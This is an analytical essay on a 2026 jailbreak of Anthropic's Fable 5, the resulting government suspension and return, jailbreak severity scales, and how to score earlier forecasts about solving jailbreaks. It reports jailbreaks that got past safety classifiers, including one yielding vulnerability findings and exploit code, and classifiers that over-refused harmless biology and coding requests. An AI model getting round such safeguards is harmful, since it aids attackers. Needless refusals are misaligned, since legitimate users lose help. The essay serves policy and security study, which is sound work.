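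Much of the alarm was about the model behind the safeguards. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. If the claim is accurate, officials had good reason to worry about anyone getting past Fable 5's safeguards, especially since RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was concerned about China's access. But the claim is about Mythos and doesn't show that anyone had obtained such help from Fable 5. Techzine considered the jailbreak trivial but admitted that it knew little about the specifics.

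An official also told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. This would explain why the administration acted over a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 but not over GPT-5.5, for which the UK institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours. The official said that models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime", although an executive order earlier that month had made testing before release voluntary and explicitly avoided licensing.

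### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had together attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before release and had found no universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's search in July also found none.

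Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider" and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It therefore tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be either narrow or very expensive to find, and to use monitoring to catch those that succeeded. To allow this monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it said was a real drawback in its dealings with them.

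By June 30 Anthropic had dropped the word "currently" and was saying that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. The mathematical results don't establish that, but its earlier, weaker claim has good support because the UK institute reported in December 2025, before Fable 5 existed, finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Anthropic also warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. This is believable if the standard forbids every narrow jailbreak, but much less so if the government only wanted developers to delay their most capable models by a few weeks or to fix jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic was answering the strictest version of the demand, which was also the easiest to rebut.

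On June 12 Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak in which the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker might use). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models that Anthropic asked for the exploit could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

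Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response did not match what the report contained. She said the model had given the kind of help that defenders need from AI. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic shared the report with her.

The tests on other models are good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the technique, which someone might have used to look for more serious flaws in other software. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the restrictions.

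### The safety margin

Anthropic called Amazon's finding a borderline case because, in its view, the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic explained in July how it divides requests about cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
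| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The publisher of detective novels could use a margin too. Its classifier must withhold the murderer's name, but it might also block questions about who inherits the house. Most readers who ask about the inheritance aren't trying to find out who the murderer is, and the publisher would rather answer them. It blocks their questions to make the murderer's name harder to extract, since a reader who gets past the classifier may learn only who inherits.

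Anthropic believed that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was of this minor kind. It distinguished minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and from universal ones.

The margin makes a simple count of jailbreaks misleading. If the publisher also blocks discussion of the inheritance, readers have one more thing to extract, so they may find more jailbreaks even though the murderer's name is safer. Under the literal standard, a developer would look better with no margin, which is a strong argument against treating every bypass as a failure.

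A developer can also use the margin to make a real failure sound like a near miss. In its July list, Anthropic puts writing exploits in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 should block, and separately states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The exploit in Amazon's report therefore seems to fall outside the margin. Anthropic has a good reply, that much weaker models could write the same code, but that would make the finding minor because it gave little uplift, not because it fell within the margin.

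### The terms of the return

On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Lutnick, Anthropic had promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government when it found malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

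Anthropic listed four commitments of its own. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help test them. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research. It would also work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard.

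None of these terms requires a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic said the answers that still got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. If 1 percent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The 99 percent figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a modified version.

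When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. For those flaws, the classifier may only have changed which model answers. Its value depends on whether it also stops people from using the technique to find flaws that only a model like Mythos could find.

The repair inconvenienced harmless users. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging. It had already set a much wider safety margin than in any earlier release when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, so that margin was not a concession to the government. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic later blocked fewer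 harmless biology requests while keeping a margin, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Whatever officials had demanded in June, they accepted an imperfect repair and better access to future models. Techzine reports that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the episode, released its GPT-5.6 models in stages. The UK institute reportedly found universal jailbreaks for one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every round of testing before launch, so it could not have met a literal demand for safeguards that cannot be bypassed either. Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that by August 4 the White House had completed a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models.

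### How the draft severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the crisis on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, it argued, developers don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, whose report had started the dispute, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

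In July Anthropic published the draft as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
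- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

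An assessor may raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to explain away a high score. Anthropic suggests raising the level if a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or if it becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw gets a serious rating in December 2021 but CJS-0 today. The model's output is essentially the same in both cases, and the rating changes only because the assessor compares that output with the tools available at the time.

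The jailbreak Amazon reported would probably score CJS-0 too. If Anthropic's tests were right, much weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in the report, so the capability gain was zero. A finding that led the government to restrict two models would get the lowest rating on the scale. That may be the right result, but it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever scores the first axis.

The rule against lowering a score doesn't help much here, because it applies only after the assessor has scored the axes. A developer that wants a low rating doesn't need to lower the final level if it can argue that the capability gain was zero. It can make that argument by choosing which other models to test and by testing only the answers in the original report. Amazon or the government might have preferred to ask what else the technique could unlock.

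The moving baseline also makes capability gain a poor measure of public safety, because a jailbreak's score can fall while the public becomes less safe. Suppose that a jailbreak of Fable 5 lets novices carry out an attack that no other available tool makes possible. Six months later, another company releases a model that will help anyone with the same attack. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, but more people can now carry out the attack. The lower score still makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair first, because fixing Fable 5 would no longer stop many attackers.

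### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework later in 2026. It also covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

The Forum kept the four axes under slightly different names and put them into two groups. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Each axis runs from 0 to 3, and the final rating runs from low to critical.

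| What the assessor scores | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
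| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The most important change is to the top score on the first axis. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets that score for what it would let an attacker do, such as work at an expert's level, while under the Forum's version it gets it for restoring roughly the abilities that the model would have without safeguards. Testers can check the Forum's criterion more easily, by giving the same tasks to a protected and an unprotected copy of the model. But usually only the developer has the unprotected copy, so outsiders would need the developer's help.

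Capability gain also matters more in the Forum's version than in Anthropic's draft. In the draft, a capability gain score of zero ends the calculation, and otherwise the assessor adds all four scores. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak with little capability gain therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use. The article doesn't mention an equivalent of Anthropic's rule that an assessor may raise a rating but not lower it.

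The Forum was more careful, stressing that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and existing ratings for software flaws. This usefully corrects the word "informational". The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, so there is no record yet of how well the framework works.

### Who does the grading

Software security has long used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber warned in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that organizations came to rely on it too much. The scores describe how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system matters. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at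 random. It also reports that a US federal directive has replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that considers more context.

Both jailbreak scales could give the same rating to a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, although the agent could do far more damage. Resilient Cyber thinks organizations would have to adjust the scores for their own systems and predicts, based on experience with CVSS, that most won't.

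The newsletter's author also doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades. Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar complaint about developers' safety policies. He would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organization that is developing its own scoring system for AI. He acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as people from government agencies and universities. Moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

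Independent authorship would not be enough if developers still did the scoring. Amazon could take its disagreement with Anthropic to the White House, but few researchers have that option. Gleave and co-authors report that developers decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Anthropic has promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and to respond immediately to the most severe class. The response begins once someone has confirmed the severity, and the draft doesn't give that job to anyone outside the company.

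## A fair standard for scoring the original predictions

How an old prediction scores depends on who writes the test and when, as does the severity rating of a jailbreak. People who think developers corrected their goal can say that jailbreaks have become much harder, as optimists expected, while those who think developers retreated can reply that the optimists expected jailbreaks to disappear. To judge between them, we need the original wording of the predictions and scoring rules that are fair to both sides.

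### What people predicted

People made at least five different predictions about jailbreaks. Some thought jailbreaks would disappear, while others thought developers would patch them until few remained. Some expected better models to resist them without extra safeguards, some expected jailbreaks to stop mattering, and the most pessimistic thought no progress was possible. The predictions of six people who wrote between 2022 and 2024 cover much of this range, although a different six might score better or worse.

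In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, Scott Alexander wrote about jailbreaks on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He began with an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to train a story-writing model never to include violent scenes. Redwood had to find and correct 6,000 bad answers to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, but warned that "you might never get to zero".

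Suppose every 6,000 corrections halve the failure rate. Reducing failures from one in ten to less than one in a million would take 17 halvings, or 102,000 corrections, but no number of corrections would reduce them to zero. The prediction that few jailbreaks will remain could therefore come true even if the prediction that none will remain never does.

Alexander expected something similar for ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI might never fully control its models, but that "maybe in a few months or years" it would approach "the usual level of computer security". He meant that "Mossad and a few obsessives" (Mossad is Israel's foreign intelligence agency) could still break the safeguards, while everyone else would use the model as intended. He thought this level of security would stop being good enough once a single failure could be disastrous.

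In the same essay, under the heading "Intelligence (Probably) Won't Save You", Alexander doubted that better models would resist jailbreaks on their own. ChatGPT could explain very well what it was supposed to do and why, and then do something else. But he had heard rumors that smarter models did a little better, so he didn't rule the idea out.

The boldest forecast came from David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In mid-2024 he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of that year. John David Pressman then opened a market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. In Pressman's paraphrase, davidad's "solved" meant that a developer could put a model with dangerous abilities online and be reasonably certain that users would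 not gain access to those abilities.

A new paper had convinced davidad to say this publicly. It described a method called circuit breakers, which trains a model to erase its internal representation of harmful material. Dan Hendrycks, one of the method's developers, was more careful. Posting as Dan H, he wrote that "jailbreak robustness is looking easier than expected", but denied having claimed that jailbreaks were "solved once and for all". His team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week.

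In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the argument that jailbreaks show AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". A commenter on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* defended this by pointing out that a human carries out the jailbreak. On this view, a jailbroken model is still under human control, though no longer the developer's.

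The security researcher Nicholas Carlini was the most skeptical of the six. Willison (2024) quoted him that September as saying there were "a million and one ways" to rephrase a question that a model had refused. This problem reminded him of image-recognition software, where attackers found mistakes easily but researchers "had a very hard time coming up with actually effective defenses".

None of the six said that no prompt would ever work or that progress was impossible. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* came closer to the pessimistic extreme, citing Wolf and colleagues' theorem as proof that jailbreaking "cannot be fixed, only made incrementally harder". The theorem doesn't prove this claim for models behind a classifier, and even this commenter allowed for some progress.

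### Rules for scoring

A scorer should read a prediction as informed readers understood it when it appeared, because people acted on that reading. A company that believed davidad in mid-2024 might have planned to release a dangerous model at the end of the year. Learning in January that "solved" had only meant "harder" would not have helped that company.

This rule also protects forecasters from absurdly literal readings. If someone says that spam is a solved problem, nobody takes this to mean that no unwanted email will ever arrive. Similarly, readers would assume that a model with "solved" jailbreaks was still useful. During 2024 Hendrycks told the Manifold traders that three models partly based on circuit breakers remained unbroken in a contest with about 500 registrants. Another trader replied that models of this kind also refused to explain how to grow roses. The traders agreed that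 a solution had to be something a company would be willing to release. Although they agreed on this only after seeing some results, the condition was hardly new. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024), which examined the published version of the method that July, listed increased refusals of harmless prompts as its first topic.

The scorer should also choose the test and the date before looking at the results. Pressman did this well in most respects. His market would resolve "yes" if, before the end of 2024, three respected experts said publicly that they believed jailbreaks had been solved in principle. He didn't require companies to have deployed the solution, because he suspected they would be slow to adopt it.

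His weak point was the choice of judges. The list of acceptable experts included Pressman and davidad, who had both bet on "yes". After a trader pointed this out, Pressman offered to sell his shares and promised to publish a full explanation if he ever relied on his own opinion to settle the market. Another person on the list had decided not to bet, which is better practice because a judge with no stake doesn't have to persuade anyone of their honesty.

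Nobody who scores a 2022 prediction in 2026 can follow this rule completely, because they already know much of what happened. The best substitute is to take the test from the original text, or to ask someone who hasn't seen the results to write one. A prediction that comes true after its deadline should still count as a miss, so davidad's forecast for 2024 would still be wrong if someone built a model in 2030 that met his definition.

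The scorer should give developers and forecasters no credit for reaching a goal that nobody predicted, but should record the progress separately. The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours of expert work is an achievement, and it surprised at least one expert. Davies said he would have been "very happy to hear" six months earlier that a model would take his team that long. But he thought defenders were "a long way from cracking it", so the result doesn't show that anyone solved the problem.

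In 2022, before Anthropic had published any policy, Alexander predicted something close to the developers' new goal. His "usual level of computer security" resembles what they now say they are aiming for, so they didn't invent the idea after failing at something else. But a blogger's forecast doesn't show that the companies held this goal at the time.

The scorer should leave a claim unscored if it is too vague to test. Alexander also wrote that OpenAI would "probably solve its immediate PR problem", meaning that journalists would no longer easily trick its chatbot into offensive statements. This is the closest any of the six came to predicting that jailbreaks would stop mattering. He gave no date and didn't say how many embarrassing articles would count as a problem. Readers could call the prediction right because OpenAI has thrived, or wrong because newspapers still print such stories.

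Pessimists should have to meet the same conditions. "Someone will always find a jailbreak" is very hard to get wrong, since one successful prompt anywhere would confirm it. When a critic of circuit breakers predicted that people would "easily find reliable jailbreaks", Hendrycks asked whether "easily" meant that an automated attack would succeed sometimes or most of the time. Without an answer, the critic could claim to have been right after a single success in a thousand attempts.

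### How much the reading changes a score

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts that come with a probability:

score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose that in 2023 the manager of the detective publisher's website gave an 80 percent chance that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of 2026. By then, every ordinary reader who tries to get a murderer's name fails, but one specialist succeeds. If "solved" means that no jailbreak works, jailbreaks weren't solved, and the manager scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it means that ordinary users fail, they were solved, and she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

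The forecast and the facts are the same in both cases, but one score is 16 times the other. The manager did much worse than someone who said 50 percent on the literal reading, and much better on the other. A skeptic who gave a 20 percent chance scores 0.04 on the literal reading and 0.64 on the other. Each can therefore get the better score by choosing the definition afterwards.

A scorer who can't tell which meaning readers had in mind should report both scores. Averaging them would give the manager and the skeptic 0.34 each, which would hide the fact that one of them forecast well and the other badly, though we don't know which.

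Even a forecast with a number and a deadline can have this problem. The critic of circuit breakers gave a probability of 0.8 that within three months someone would find "good token-only jailbreaks" (ones that use only text) for whatever version the developers released openly. If the jailbreak that Hendrycks's team found by hand was of that version and counts as "good", the critic scores 0.04. If "good" means that a technique works reliably on most requests, that jailbreak might not qualify. The critic would then score 0.64 unless someone found a better one in time.

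This forecast also surprised Hendrycks because it implied a 20 percent chance that nobody would find a jailbreak in three months, which he said would be "the most amazing advance in robustness ever". He would have called it a tremendous advance if finding one took more than a day. The critic sounded pessimistic, but by Hendrycks's account the forecast was optimistic compared with how earlier defenses had fared. Pessimists' tone can be misleading, which is a good reason to ask them for probabilities.

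A low score on an easy question also means little. Someone who gave a 99 percent chance that at least one prompt would jailbreak ChatGPT in 2024 scores 0.0001, and someone who said 95 percent scores 0.0025. Both did very well, but so did nearly everyone else who thought about the question. To find out who understood the subject, we need questions on which informed people disagreed at the time.

One bad score doesn't show that someone is a bad forecaster. A person whose 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time will still score 0.64 on one in five of them. Their average will be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is clearly better than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50 percent. We can judge which of the six statements held up, but six is far too few to rank the people who made them.

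### The verdicts

Of the six statements in the table, only two have a clear verdict.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, December 2022: "maybe in a few months or years" only a few experts will break OpenAI's safeguards | Developers will patch jailbreaks until few remain | No score | "Maybe" is too weak to be right or wrong; the outcome also differs by type of request |
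| Alexander, December 2022: intelligence "probably" won't save you | Doubts that better models will resist unaided | Right so far | More capable models have been only slightly harder to jailbreak |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023: "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method" | Jailbreaks don't show that AI is hard to control | Not a prediction | Nothing that happened later could confirm or refute it |
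| Davidad, mid-2024: a solved problem by the end of 2024 | Jailbreaks will be eliminated, in a practical sense | Wrong | No useful model met his definition by the deadline |
| Hendrycks, mid-2024: robustness "is looking easier than expected" | Developers will make progress | No score | No date, no measure, and no statement of what people had expected |
| Carlini, September 2024: effective defenses were very hard to find for image recognition | Doubts that defenses will work | No score | A comparison with the past, without a forecast |

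Davidad's forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading. Anthropic's prototype classifiers refused too many harmless questions, and a universal jailbreak defeated a more practical version in February 2025. By mid-December 2024, the Manifold traders gave "yes" only a 4 percent chance.

One trader, Charles Foster, raised a reading that might have helped davidad. He asked whether it would count if a company banned everyone who tried to jailbreak its model, so that nobody got dangerous help in practice even though the model remained vulnerable. Davidad's definition, as Pressman paraphrased it, seems to allow this, because it concerns what users actually get. Another commenter answered that people in AI safety usually reject such solutions because one success could be catastrophic. The verdict would have depended on this dispute if a company had shown by December 2024 that bans kept users from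 getting dangerous help, but there is no public evidence that any company had.

The davidad entry also shows why progress should be recorded separately. He was right that researchers were about to make models much more resistant, as the layered safeguards of 2025 showed. That doesn't make his forecast right, but someone who believed him would have anticipated the next two years better than someone who expected no improvement.

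Alexander's doubt about intelligence has held up well. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its December 2025 report that it had not seen strong evidence that more capable systems are more resilient without additional safeguards. If we read "probably" as 75 percent, he scores about 0.06. His claim was about intelligence in general and had no deadline, so we can only say that it has been right so far. Developers now put classifiers around their best models, so outsiders seldom see how well those models would resist attacks without them, and much smarter models might behave differently.

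His other forecast is the hardest to judge. "Maybe" suggests a probability near 50 percent, which would score about 0.25 whatever happened. Even if he had written "probably", whether he was right would depend on which requests he meant. For help with weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly fits his description, since it withstood FAR.AI's search of public techniques but reportedly not the UK institute's experts.

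But apart from nuclear secrets, Alexander's examples were mostly offensive statements, car theft and illegal drugs, which developers have put less effort into blocking. In December 2025 the UK institute found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up still worked on some systems. A May 2026 article in The Spokesman-Review called the leading companies' guardrails "surprisingly easy to break".

This evidence all concerns people who set out to break the safeguards, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users fail. A company could help settle the matter by publishing the share of users who try to get forbidden help and give up. Until one does, supporters of Alexander's forecast can cite the evidence about weapons and critics the evidence about other subjects, but neither side can show what "everyone else" does.

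Belrose and Pope's essay often comes up in these arguments, but it shouldn't count for either side. They were asking whether people can control an AI, and a jailbreak shows that at least one person can. A developer that wants to prevent misuse has a different problem, because the person in control may be the attacker. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* takes the opposite view of what jailbreaks reveal, and one of its commenters suggested the more modest reading that they show alignment is imperfect. This disagreement is about what "control" and "alignment" mean, so counting jailbreaks in 2026 couldn't settle it.

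Hendrycks and Carlini had a disagreement that a well-written question could have tested. Both compared chat models with image recognition. Carlini took the long failure to protect image-recognition software as a warning. Hendrycks agreed that progress there had been "extraordinarily slow", but thought language models might be different.

Suppose Hendrycks and Carlini had each estimated the probability that, by the end of 2025, experts would need more than five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in at least one leading model. This happened, so whoever gave the higher probability, presumably Hendrycks, would have scored better. If the question had been whether any leading model would defeat the UK institute's experts altogether, Carlini would presumably have scored better, because none did. Both men may have been right about what they meant, but neither wrote down a test,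 so we can't judge from their remarks which of them understood the problem better.

### Whether strict scoring punishes plain speakers

An obvious objection to these verdicts is that davidad gets the worst one because he was the clearest. He named a date and let people pin down what he meant, and his prediction is the only one in the table marked "wrong". Hendrycks and Carlini were vaguer and avoided that verdict. If scorers treat people this way, forecasters have good reason never to say anything definite.

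Statements too vague to score should not count as correct. Someone who makes ten of them has no record of accuracy. A scorer can show this by reporting how many of a person's statements were testable and how accurate those were.

When comparing people who claim to be forecasters, a scorer could go further and give each untestable forecast 0.25, the score for saying 50 percent. Suppose one person makes ten clear forecasts at 80 percent and eight come true. Their average score is 0.16, which beats the 0.25 given to someone who was vague about the same ten questions. In general, if a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, a forecast with probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25.

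Plain speakers would lose under this system only if they were overconfident. Someone who says 80 percent every time must be right more than 65 percent of the time to beat 0.25. If only five of the ten forecasts come true, their average score is 0.34. That penalty seems fair, because people who relied on those forecasts would have been misled.

A scorer should penalize vagueness only when someone presents a statement as a forecast or later claims credit for it. Carlini was explaining why the problem reminded him of an older one, and Belrose and Pope were arguing about what jailbreaks mean, so it would be unreasonable to mark them down for missing something they never set out to predict. But if Carlini's admirers said in 2026 that he had foreseen the failure of every defense, they should have to quote where he said so.

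Scoring plainly worded forecasts more generously would create a worse problem. If a scorer let "solved by the end of 2024" mean "noticeably better by the end of 2025", the forecaster would get attention for a bold claim and later get credit for a modest one. Companies could do the same with promises about their safeguards. A scorer could be kinder to davidad by letting forecasters clarify their wording at any time before the results are in, and by saying openly that a clear forecast that fails is more useful than a vague one that can't fail. Because his forecast was clear, people knew what to check in December 2024, and they learned that circuit breakers had not been enough.
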